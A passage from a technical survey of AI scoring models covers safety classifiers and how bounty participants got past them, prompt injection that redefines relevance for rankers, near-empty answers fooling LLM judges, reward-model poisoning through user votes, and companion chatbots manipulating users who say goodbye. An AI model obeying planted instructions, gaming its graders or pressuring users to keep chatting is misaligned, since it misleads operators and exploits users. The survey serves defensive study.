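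Reranking's contribution is easier to see in how well Sparrow used evidence. When Sparrow gave evidence with a reply, annotators judged whether the reply was plausible and whether the evidence supported it. The table gives the percentage of these replies that met both conditions.

| Policy | Without best-of-eight | With best-of-eight |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 70 | 71 |
| Fine-tuned | 57 | 76 |
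| Reinforcement learning | 68 | 78 |

The reinforcement learning policy in the middle column already chose between two replies, one with a search and one without. With best-of-eight, training raised the figure from 71% to 78%. Reranking added 10 points or more for the trained policies, but only 1 point for the prompted policy. That 1-point gain understates the benefit of reranking, which also raised from 70% to 88% the share of relevant turns on which the prompted policy gave evidence.

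Another experiment, without search or reranking, shows why Sparrow needed a rule model. Training on the preference score alone made replies much more popular but also more likely to break rules. A live selector that used only the preference model would probably have the same effects, though less strongly.

### Classifiers that block answers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are also learned scorers of safety, but they block text instead of ranking it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained them on examples that a language model wrote from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. One classifier checks the user's prompt. Another estimates, after each token the policy writes, whether the full answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

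The main aim was to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get around its safeguards on most questions in a dangerous field. The field here was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 actively participated. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and could earn up to $15,000 per report. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to deploy.

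The participants had more success against the grader, another learned scorer, which was used to measure the defence. This language model marked each answer against a checklist of expected details, and the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited its marking. Some drew out very long answers that matched checklist items simply because of their length. Others reworded the questions to sound so innocent that the answers were probably much less useful to a criminal than their marks indicated.

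Sharma and colleagues then built a version that needed less compute, using a smaller model, more examples of harmless content and new thresholds. It increased the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. In automated tests, 86% of synthetic jailbreak attempts succeeded without the classifiers, compared with 4.4% with them.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a classifier-guarded system to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons for participants to get past. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Four participants got past all eight questions, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them used a universal jailbreak and that another came close.

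Anthropic argues that the demo was easier to beat than a real deployment would be. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally investigate suspicious accounts and update the classifiers once it noticed a weakness.

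### What changed in the 2026 version

Further testing found two broad weaknesses in the original design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless material, or get the policy to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless when read without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that two such disguises lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The gap between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

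The team replaced the separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. This worked better but used 50% more computation. To reduce this, they added a lightweight first stage that passes only suspicious conversations to the larger classifier.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the policy's internal activations. It adds almost no computation, because the policy already produces those activations. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The system then combines the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe and 45% on the classifier.

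The table compares the versions. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight test questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Relative compute | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
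| Two-stage exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Computational overhead fell sharply, and Anthropic puts the final system's at roughly 1% of the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also reports an 87% reduction in refusals, measured against the 0.38% from 2025. Compared with the rebuilt older system in the table, the reduction is only about a third, and the two intermediate versions refused less than the final one.

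The evidence of robustness is good for the exchange design but limited for the final version alone. The three newer systems together had 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate. At the old rate, the final version's 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The guarded models, the prizes and some of the questions also changed between tests.

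Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,736 hours. Nobody in the programme found one for the two-stage version either, but outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The lack of a known universal jailbreak for the final system therefore depends on how hard people have looked as well as how strong the system is.

### From a gate to a guide

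The classifiers block text, while Sparrow's reward models guided its answers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches in future by using classifier signals when sampling answers. Some of Anthropic's lessons would carry over to reward models that guide answers. These models also need to see the prompt to recognise a disguised answer. Combining scorers that make different mistakes should help too, and the probe and the external classifier disagreed with each other more than two external classifiers did.

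A scorer wouldn't give the same protection as a guide that it gives as a gate, because a guide searches for answers that score well. Suppose a hostile prompt makes the policy write an openly harmful answer 90% of the time and a disguised one 10% of the time, and the scorer rates the disguised answers as safe. A gate blocks the open answers, so each attempt succeeds 10% of the time. If the system instead draws eight answers and returns the one that scores safest, it returns a disguised answer 57% of the time. The other 43% of the time, all eight are openly harmful and it returns one of them, because ranking alone can't refuse. A gate after the ranking would block those openly harmful answers but not the disguised ones.

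A persistent user could also reach 57% against the gate by trying eight times, but the gate would usually block several of those attempts, which the operator could notice. A guide makes the eight draws internally, on a single query. However, an attacker learns from each visible block that the classifier caught something, while a guide can reveal less by returning a different answer.

Anthropic's refusal rates don't apply to reward models used as guides either. The team set most of the classifiers' thresholds to flag about 0.1% of a public collection of chats, which calibrates only one point on the scale. A guide compares scores along the whole scale, including the scores of two harmless answers, which may differ for no meaningful reason. When a guide makes a mistake, the user gets a slightly worse answer instead of a refusal, so the operator may never find out.

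Both kinds of system may have to score unfinished text, which is difficult because a harmful answer can open with harmless sentences. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's output over 16 tokens and weighted its training towards the places where it most strongly predicted harm. This let the probe score a harmless opening as harmless, even if harm came later. That suits a gate, which only has to act when the harm appears, but a guide would do better with advance warning. The best of three token-by-token methods that Chittepu and colleagues tested used a scorer that had learned to predict the finished answer's reward from its opening.

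### Guided safety methods and fixed prompts

Researchers usually test guided safety methods on fixed sets of prompts, which they or others wrote without access to the finished defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the defence and keeps changing the prompt to get around it. The two tests can give very different results. In Anthropic's results from early 2025, the classifiers stopped more than 95% of the synthetic attempts, some of which used methods absent from their training data, yet a member of the public found a universal jailbreak in the demo within a week. As with RewardBench 2, a good average on a fixed set of prompts doesn't rule out a single successful attack, which an attacker can then reuse.

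Three recent methods use a safety scorer to change what the policy writes, and their main tests all used fixed prompts.

**Lagrangian reward augmentation**, which Chittepu and colleagues published in July 2026, scores each answer by its helpfulness minus λ times its predicted harm. The developer sets a limit on the average harm score, then uses a binary search on a small set of prompts to find the λ that meets it. The search works because average harm falls steadily as λ rises.

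Chittepu and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 1,024 prompts from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. Separate reward models rated best-of-N with the chosen λ as more helpful than SafeDPO, a method that retrains the policy, and about as harmless. Safe RLHF, which also retrains the policy, did better overall. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers instead, changing λ made little difference. They attribute this to the judge barely distinguishing helpfulness from harmlessness. Its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward models.

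The budget gives little protection against a determined user because it limits only average predicted harm. If one prompt in a thousand were hostile, the system could give the worst possible answer to every hostile prompt and barely change the average. An answer that fooled the harm scorer wouldn't count against the budget.

*Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) adjusts the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the policy model. The method adds small random changes to the embeddings, generates an answer for each version, and scores the answers with OpenAI's moderation service. It uses the differences in score to estimate which direction reduces harm, moves the embeddings that way, and repeats until the score falls below 0.1 or it has made ten attempts.

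No flagged answers remained for four of the five models. With Qwen3-14B, for example, the number fell from 165 to 0 on 2,000 adversarial prompts. With the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, it fell from 278 to 59. The adjustment took 8 to 29 seconds on average, depending on the model and the prompts.

These figures mostly show that the method can get low harm scores from the moderation service, because the same service guided the changes and graded the results. Any harmful answers the search found that the service scored too low would have counted as successes. Saglam and Kalogerias also tried reversing the method to make answers more harmful, and this failed. However, that attack targeted the policy's embeddings and didn't test whether a person could write a prompt that leads the search to a harmful answer with a low score.

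**CARE** checks text before the user sees it. In the version that Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested most, the system holds back the latest 40 tokens while a guard model checks the answer so far. If the guard finds it unsafe, the system erases those tokens and has the policy write a short criticism of its own answer, beginning with an apology. The policy then continues from there, and the system can do this up to five times.

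On BeaverTails prompts, an openly available classifier labeled 4.53% of the answers harmful, compared with 10.06% when the system erased the text and simply tried again. The quality score fell slightly, from 58.3 to 56.0. Users waited for an average of 57 tokens, including the initial 40.

Hu and colleagues also tested a form of guided decoding that uses the guard's score to choose tokens. At its strongest setting, 11.59% of answers were harmful when it guided every token. Guiding only after the guard had found a problem lowered this to 6.59% and also improved quality. Leaving unflagged text alone seems sensible, since the scorer then has fewer chances to make it worse.

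Retrying has the same weakness as best-of-N, because each retry is another chance for a disguised harmful passage to get past the guard. The self-criticism may reduce this risk by making the policy more likely to refuse.

With a 20-token buffer, the harmful share levelled off at around 4.5%, even with as many as 28 retries. A single retry with a 60-token buffer brought it down to about 1% but reduced quality somewhat. Erasing more text probably helps because the guard often detects harm only after the policy has started a harmful response. Erasing more wouldn't help against a user who found a disguise that the guard never detects, and Hu and colleagues did not have anyone look for one.

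## Chai: a reward model trained on users' behaviour

Chai Research runs a companion app where people talk to characters that act as friends, mentors or figures from fiction. It trained a reward model on what users did while chatting, whereas Sparrow's reward models learned from the judgements of paid annotators. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes live tests in which Chai's reward model chose every reply that some users received.

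The paper says millions of people use the app each day. That may be too high, since Chai's founder, William Beauchamp, gave a figure of 1.4 million two years later in the Latent Space podcast interview *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chai AI with >1.4m DAU*.

The policy was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which Chai had fine-tuned on novels because ordinary conversation data made it bland. At each turn, it generated four candidate replies. A much smaller model built on GPT-2 scored them, and the app sent the one with the highest score (best-of-N with N = 4).

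### Labels without annotators

Chai took three kinds of label from its logs:

- Continuation: a reply counts as engaging if the user sends at least K more messages after it. With K at 1, only the last reply of a conversation counts as a failure. K = 2 worked best.
- Retry: a reply counts as a failure if the user pressed the button that asks for a different one.
- Star rating: the app asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars, and a reply counts as engaging if it reached a chosen number of stars.

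The training set held 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a reply from the chatbot. A conversation with twenty replies appeared twenty times, ending at a different reply each time.

Users' behaviour provides plenty of labels for training a reward model. Chai Research wrote in a blog post that its app served over 70 million replies a day, of which users retried about 20%, edited 3% and rated 1%. By then the company had added edits as a fourth signal and expanded the dataset to 170 million rows.

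The labels are also crude. People stop chatting because the phone rings, or because they have used up the 70 messages a day that Chai allowed free users in 2022. These endings have little to do with the wording of the last reply, so they mostly add noise. Star ratings varied little, with 84% of rated replies getting the full four stars. A reward model trained to predict whether a reply would get four stars lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which is within the margin of error.

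### What the A/B tests found

In most tests, Chai randomly assigned users to the chatbot with or without a reward model and compared average conversation length over about twelve hours. It also ran a thirty-day test on new users, with at least 10,000 in each group, to measure retention, the share still using the app on day 30. The table gives the changes in the thirty-day test relative to the group without a reward model.

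| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The paper's abstract reports that the method lengthened conversations by up to 70%, "which translates to" a rise of more than 30% in retention. But the reward model that raised retention by 30% lengthened conversations by 17%. The 70% figure deserves some caution, because the largest increase in any of the paper's tables is 51%, from a short test, and the text has "X%" in a few places where a result should be. The retention result is better documented, but it is a relative change, and the paper doesn't give the share of users who stayed.

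A small change in the chance that a user leaves after each reply can make conversations much longer. Chai's blog post gives an average of 11 replies per conversation. If users were equally likely to leave after any reply, the chance of leaving would be 1 in 11, or 9.1%. Lengthening the average conversation by 23.6% would only require lowering that chance to 7.4%.

The reward model in the table with the biggest effect on conversation length had the smallest effect on retention. The gap in retention between the first two rows is 12.6 points, about twice the combined uncertainty, so chance may explain some of it. The mismatch matters because Chai said it ran retention tests only on reward models that had beaten the previous best on conversation length. Applied strictly, that rule would have excluded the retry model from retention testing, even though it did twice as well as the continuation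 model on retention, the outcome Chai cared about most.

Conversations kept getting longer as the number of candidates rose. Going from 4 to 16 added another 13.6%, but Chai stayed with 4 because of the cost and the delay (each extra second shortened conversations by about 3%). The longer conversations aren't evidence that 16 candidates are safe from the decline that Khalaf and colleagues describe, because conversation length is nearly the same thing as the proxy reward here and could keep rising through such a decline.

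### Engagement as a proxy reward

The continuation model predicts whether users will keep chatting, and the study's main result is that users kept chatting. If the true reward is how much good the app does its users, the study did not measure it.

Retention is somewhat more independent, because none of the labels refers to day 30 and people are free to delete an app they dislike. Users also asked for retries less often. Together these are decent evidence that people preferred the selected replies, but they don't show whether users came back because the app cheered them up or came back and regretted it.

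Chai's researchers later acknowledged part of this in *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), which notes that retention "may not perfectly align with the metrics that are of true interest". The paper adds another measure, the average time each user spends on the app, but this has the same limitation. The company's current *Applied Research* page gives monetization and engagement as its examples of metrics that better AI improves.

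A continuation label seems most likely to go wrong when users say goodbye. Suppose a user writes that it's time for bed. A friendly "good night" will usually be the last reply, so it gets a label of 0. A reply that asks one more question, or sounds hurt, will sometimes draw an answer and get a 1. A reward model trained on enough such examples would learn to prefer the second kind of reply, even if no one at the company wanted that.

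*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested several companion apps, including Chai, for manipulative replies to users who say goodbye. The researchers had GPT play the user for a few turns, sent a natural farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and checked the response for manipulation. Their categories of manipulation include implying that the user's departure hurts the chatbot and pressing the user with questions. They studied the apps from outside, so their work doesn't connect any reply to Chai's reward model.

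Meta found the opposite exploit, in which a policy learned to say goodbye too often. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart emoji, then used it to train the policy behind Meta's assistant. Users often give hearts at the end of a pleasant chat, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. In a live test, the most strongly optimised policy earned 28% more hearts, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also said "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.7%, sometimes turn after turn to a user who hadn't tried to leave. Neither this label nor the one that lowers the reward for goodbyes has much to do with whether the user wanted to leave.

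A second Meta team tried both continuation and thumbs-up labels for its character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, concluded that reward models trained on these signals were too easy to exploit for direct use in reinforcement learning. They list four faults:

- Users skip the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the model favours long answers over questions.
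- Users give the thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery is common.
- The ratio of positive to negative labels differs a lot between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the model can score the type instead of the reply.
- The model pays too much attention to the mood of earlier turns.

A live selector like Chai's should be less affected by the last two. All the candidates for a turn share the same conversation, so a bonus for the conversation's type or mood raises every score about equally and doesn't change which one is chosen. Selection would amplify the biases towards long answers and flattery, because candidates differ in both.

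A reward model trained on user traffic scored version 12 of Meta's chatbot higher than its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual 50% to 65%. But in the live test, engagement among active users, Meta's own measure of success, fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. The failure came from training the policy, but a company that selects replies live could watch for the same sign.

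### The heaviest users count the most

Users unintentionally shape Chai's scorer. On one day in October 2022, half of the app's conversations had ten or fewer messages, and 1.2% had more than 500. About half the messages in a conversation come from the chatbot, so in every 100 conversations, the shortest 50 contain at most about 250 chatbot replies in total, and the longest 1.2% contain at least about 300.

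If Chai sampled replies evenly, a small number of very long conversations supplied more training examples than the shorter half of all conversations. Nearly all of those examples also have a positive continuation label, because only the last reply or two of a conversation can count as failures. The reward model therefore learns to give higher scores to the kinds of replies that characters tend to write in very long chats, and it does so for all users.

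Irvine and colleagues averaged only conversations of up to 100 messages, because a few very long conversations account for so many of the messages that they make the plain average unstable. This is a reasonable statistical fix, but the reported averages don't measure how the reward model affected the people who used the app most.

### Steering the scorer on purpose

A user could also try to influence the reward model deliberately. To promote a kind of reply, they would get the chatbot to write it, then keep chatting and rate it highly. To suppress a kind of reply, they would press retry whenever it appeared. They would never see the reward model's scores. The effect would be slow, because the company must first retrain and deploy the model, but it would reach every user.

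By a rough calculation, a thousand accounts might be enough for this if they all promoted the same rare phrase. One free account at the 70-message limit produces about a millionth of Chai's daily replies, or 170 rows in an evenly sampled dataset of 170 million. A thousand accounts would produce 170,000 rows, or 0.1% of the data, which is too little to change how the model scores replies in general. But if the phrase otherwise appears in one reply in 100,000, the dataset would contain 1,700 ordinary examples of it and a hundred times as many planted ones.

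Nobody has published a test of this on Chai. The nearest evidence is *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), in which the attacker can only write prompts and vote on the answers. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and state either a truth or a falsehood, then upvotes the falsehood. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 such votes mixed with 1,800 ordinary ones. On two-option questions about an invented animal, the model's choice of the false answer rose from 5% to 65%. For fake financial news, 100 planted votes among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate to 73%, from 34% in the untouched model.

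The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. The invented facts hardly appeared until half of a 10,000-vote dataset was poisoned, and even then they appeared in only 16% of answers. But insecure code, which the model could already write, appeared in 60% of answers with the original 200 votes.

These experiments trained a policy directly on votes, so they are only indirect evidence about a reward model. Choosing among candidate replies is closer to the two-option test, where the attack did well. But Chai's reward model reads the recent conversation along with the reply, so it might learn to favour the planted phrase only after prompts like the attackers', which would be of little use to them.

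*Best-of-Venom* (2024) attacked reward models by adding poisoned comparisons to their training data. The reward models then strongly favoured the planted kind of answer. Policies trained over repeated rounds of best-of-N, on the answers the reward model scored highest, learned to produce it too. Every attack failed when the poisoning was below a certain strength. The attacker wrote the planted answers directly, which a Chai user can't do.

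*BlenderBot 3* (2022), the paper on a public chatbot designed to learn from its users, compares ways to filter out trolls. When half the users were trolls, removing suspect users left an error rate of 23%, and combining evidence about the user with evidence about each message cut this to 12%. With no trolls, the rates were 6% and 5% respectively. Judging users worked better than judging single messages because trolls tend to reoffend. An organised group could evade user-level filtering by having each account contribute only a little.

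*Learning to love diligent trolls* (2023) describes a method that stayed accurate when most users were trolls, as long as the trolls were consistent with one another. It did worse when they answered at random. The method would be hard to use on Chai because it compares each user's record with the crowd's, and a reply on Chai normally has one reader. Han and colleagues tried lightly filtering out adversarial feedback, but this made little difference. They left it in their data and relied on a separate safety reward to offset it.

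### Later work at Chai

By early 2025 the app was generating 16 candidates for each reply, according to Beauchamp's interview with Latent Space. It doesn't display replies word by word, as most chatbots do, because the reward model has to score all 16 first. Beauchamp said the simplest version of that model predicts whether the user will respond.

Chai had also started to host language models from outside developers and rank them by having users choose between pairs of replies, with about 5,000 replies per model. Beauchamp said training any model to swear could make it 20% funnier, and worried that such gains were superficial.

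*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) describes a way to manipulate public model rankings with honest votes, by asking questions in a language where the favoured model does well. This would be harder on Chai if the app spreads its comparisons evenly across users. With 1.4 million daily users, a thousand colluding accounts would see only three or four of a model's 5,000 replies. The behavioural labels lack this protection, because attackers can produce as many labels as their message limits allow.

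Irvine and colleagues also planned a "data fly-wheel" that would alternately retrain the policy and the reward model on the latest conversations. While the policy stays fixed, a kind of reply that users have trained the reward model to favour can be selected only when the policy happens to write it. If 1% of the policy's replies were of that kind, at least one would appear among four candidates 3.9% of the time. Training the policy on selected replies would raise that 1%, so users who had influenced the reward model would also influence the policy.

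The loop would also leave some of the reward model's mistakes uncorrected. Users react only to the reply they receive, so a good reply that the reward model underrates never gets a label. Occasionally sending a random candidate would give the company some labels for replies that the reward model hadn't selected. Beauchamp said the company's flywheel was working well by mid-2024, but he was mainly describing the fast rating of new models, and it's unclear whether Chai ever built the loop in the paper.

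## Text written to manipulate the scoring model

Someone who writes text that a scoring model evaluates can change the score immediately, without altering the model's weights, whereas Chai's users can shift a reward model only slowly, through its next round of training.

The attack works because the scorer receives its instructions and the text it grades in the same form. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines an LLM judge as a function of two inputs, the samples and a context that holds the instructions and criteria. In practice the model reads both as one sequence of tokens, so it may treat a sentence in a sample as an instruction. A reward model that outputs only a number doesn't follow instructions, but it has learned to associate certain wording with good answers, and anyone can use that wording.

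Outsiders can reach the scoring model directly in a search engine, because it scores the pages they write. The same is true of an AI system that grades grant applications, which *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) considers. In a chatbot, the policy writes the candidate answers, so an outsider has to get the policy to quote their text, much as Sparrow cited convincing web pages in answers that broke its rules. Most published experiments concern search.

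Search systems use three kinds of scorer. A retriever turns the query and every passage into lists of numbers and measures how close each passage's list is to the query's, which is fast enough for millions of passages. A trained reranker then reads the query together with each of the best hundred or so passages and scores each pair. An LLM judge can also grade passages or compare several at once. Trained rerankers are the most similar to reward models because both learn to turn a pair of texts into one number.

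### Cues that make a passage look relevant

In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) attacked five retrievers, four trained rerankers and two LLM judges with text that contained no instructions. They inserted the query or its keywords into unrelated passages or strings of random words. They also inserted unrelated sentences into relevant passages, as an advertiser might.

For retrievers and rerankers, strict success meant that the altered passage ranked first, and relaxed success meant that it ranked in the top five. The judges graded passages from 0 to 3, where a 3 counted as strict success and a 2 or 3 as relaxed success. For every model, at least one attack configuration had a success rate above 20% under the strict criterion, and at least one had a rate above 70% under the relaxed criterion. The table gives strict and relaxed success rates for five of the models, in percent.

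| Scorer | Query three times in an unrelated passage | Query three times in random words | Unrelated sentence at the end of a relevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large (retriever) | 12.0 / 34.0 | 38.6 / 73.4 | 10.7 / 76.3 |
| MonoT5-large (reranker) | 27.2 / 57.1 | 39.0 / 72.8 | 1.4 / 88.0 |
| RankT5-base (reranker) | 15.7 / 42.5 | 23.3 / 51.8 | 14.2 / 97.3 |
| GPT-4o (judge) | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 30.6 / 96.1 |
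| Llama-3.1-8B (judge) | 0.2 / 0.6 | 0.0 / 0.8 | 17.6 / 59.8 |

Repeating the query hardly affected the judges, but it often fooled the retrievers and rerankers. It worked better when the surrounding text was random words than when it was coherent. On a set of claims about climate change, pasting the claim once into an unrelated passage made MonoT5-large rank that passage first 98.9% of the time. One of the reward models that Bukharin and colleagues attacked similarly overrated answers that repeat the prompt.

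The relaxed figures in the last column overstate the failure. The judges were told to give a 2 to an answer "hidden amongst extraneous information", which fairly describes these passages. The retrievers and rerankers had already given the original passage their top score, so a place in the top five shows only that the extra sentence did little to lower its ranking. A grade of 3 is a clearer mistake, because the judges were told to reserve it for passages dedicated to the query. GPT-4o gave a 3 to 53% of passages when the unrelated sentence came first. When GPT-4o had also written the relevant passage, the figure was between 93% and 100%.

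### Instructions addressed to the ranker

Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Blind Spot*, inserted instructions to the ranking model into a passage. One version replaces the task, telling the model to ignore relevance and name the passage that contains a certain marker. The other keeps the task but redefines the most relevant passage as the one with the marker. Qian and colleagues suggest that models confuse a passage's content with the operator's instructions and don't reliably put the operator first when the two conflict.

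*The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and extended it to more models. Each model picked the better of two passages, picked the best of four, or put four in order. The team then added an attack to the end of a passage the model hadn't chosen, and counted a success if that passage now came first. The table gives success rates in percent on one set of web searches. It leaves out the replaced task for ordering because the original study's prompt contained an error, and results from the corrected prompt aren't comparable with the rest.

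| Model | Best of two, task replaced | Best of two, relevance redefined | Best of four, task replaced | Best of four, relevance redefined | Ordering four, relevance redefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.6 | 3.3 | 73.0 | 70.6 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.7 | 8.0 | 87.2 | 83.8 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.9 | 95.4 | 90.0 | 96.3 | 97.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99.1 | 71.0 | 94.9 | 90.5 | 99.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
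| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 4.4 | 3.0 | 6.3 | 5.3 | no valid output |

Flan-T5-XL, an older Google model with 3 billion parameters, resisted the manipulation almost completely and ranked clean passages nearly as well as Qwen3-8B. Yin and colleagues suggest that its encoder helps, because it reads the whole input in both directions before the model answers. They didn't isolate the encoder's effect, and Flan-T5 also differs from the other models in its training.

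Yin and colleagues then planted attacks in every irrelevant passage among 100 candidates. The average quality of the top ten results (nDCG@10, where 1 is a perfect ordering) fell from 0.66 to 0.29, below the 0.51 for a plain keyword search. The team concedes that a real attacker could rarely identify and edit all the irrelevant passages.

### Which attacks survive a full pipeline

An attacker who edits a page may also make it harder to find. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, tested this in a simulated shopping assistant. A retriever selected ten products, Qwen3-8B reranked them and kept five, and the same model recommended three. The attacks altered the description of a product that normally ranked tenth. The table gives percentages, averaged over two retrievers.

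| Attack | Still retrieved after the edit | Recommended, retrieval guaranteed | Recommended, full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction redefining relevance | 59 | 44 | 15 |
| Model-written review | 92 | 55 | 47 |
| Model-written reasoning | 95 | 50 | 54 |
| Prompt refined by tree search | 88 | 57 | 40 |
| Three attacks that optimise tokens | 71 to 77 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |

The fixed instruction lost most of its effect because it made the description less similar to the query. The model-written reasoning did slightly better in the full pipeline because it repeated the query several times, which raised its retrieval score. It also included text meant to persuade the language model.

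As the paper's summary states, the token attacks failed before they reached the final model. They succeeded only about 2% of the time even when retrieval was guaranteed, so the reranker had already stopped nearly all of them. One of the three attacks had looked much stronger in the paper that introduced it, *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025). There, 30 added tokens lifted products to an average rank between 2.4 and 5.3 on four small rerankers, where chance would give 5.5.

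Persuasive text also works on newer models. In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 recommend real businesses from a fixed set of web pages. An attacking model edited one of the pages up to twenty times and received the chosen business's rank after each attempt. The business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials, and the successful edits worked again in about 80% of fresh sessions. Plain claims about rankings and ready-made lists generally worked better than instructions. The edited page was always among the sources, so these figures don't account for cases where retrieval would miss it.

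### Near-empty answers that judges approve

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a cruder weakness when a training run went wrong. The judge received the question, a reference answer and the response, and output yes or no. The model being trained had stopped solving problems and wrote only openers such as "Thought process:", which the judge marked as correct.

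The team then tried ten near-empty responses, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution", on five sets of questions. The table gives the percentage that each judge wrongly approved, on average and for the worst combination of response and question set.

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9 | 92.0 |
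| Llama-3-70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| Master-RM-7B (retrained) | 0.1 | 2.9 |

Perhaps a judge with nothing to grade solves the problem itself and compares its own answer with the reference. Removing the question from the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's false approvals on school maths from 87.6% to zero, which fits this explanation. On open-ended questions, though, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning and taking a majority of five verdicts didn't reliably help either, lowering the 72B model's average rate to 50.9% but raising the 7B model's to 40.4%.

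To build the retrained judge, Master-RM, Zhao and colleagues took the first sentence of each of 20,000 model-written solutions and labelled them all wrong. They added these to 160,000 ordinary graded answers and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set. Master-RM agreed with human graders as well as GPT-4o did. An earlier judge trained only on the 160,000 ordinary answers already had an average false positive rate of 1.1%, so most of the improvement over the original Qwen model came from training it to grade. Adding the truncated solutions removed most of the remaining false positives.

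*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) searched for new strings by following the words that a judge model predicts are likely to come next. Unlike the gibberish exploits, these strings are mostly short, ordinary text. At least one string fooled Master-RM on 2% to 10% of questions when the strings were used as whole answers, but none fooled it when appended to a real but wrong solution. Other judges did worse on the appended strings, with average error rates of 27.5% for Llama-3.2-3B and 58.1% for Omni-Judge, a specialised maths grader.

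### Size and resistance

Larger models don't reliably resist these attacks better, and they often do worse. Yin and colleagues planted an instruction that redefined relevance in a choice between two passages. The attack succeeded 3% of the time against Qwen3-1.7B and 95% against Qwen3-32B, probably because larger models are better at following instructions, including planted ones. But it also succeeded 75% of the time against the even smaller Qwen3-0.6B. In the tests with near-empty answers, Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters balanced accuracy and robustness better than those with 32 or 72 billion.

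Training seems to matter more than size. Master-RM, which has 7 billion parameters, made far fewer of these mistakes than o1 or GPT-4o. GPT-6 Astra's high resistance to planted instructions also suggests that developers can train a large model to ignore them, at least when it works as an assistant.

### From ranking pages to choosing answers

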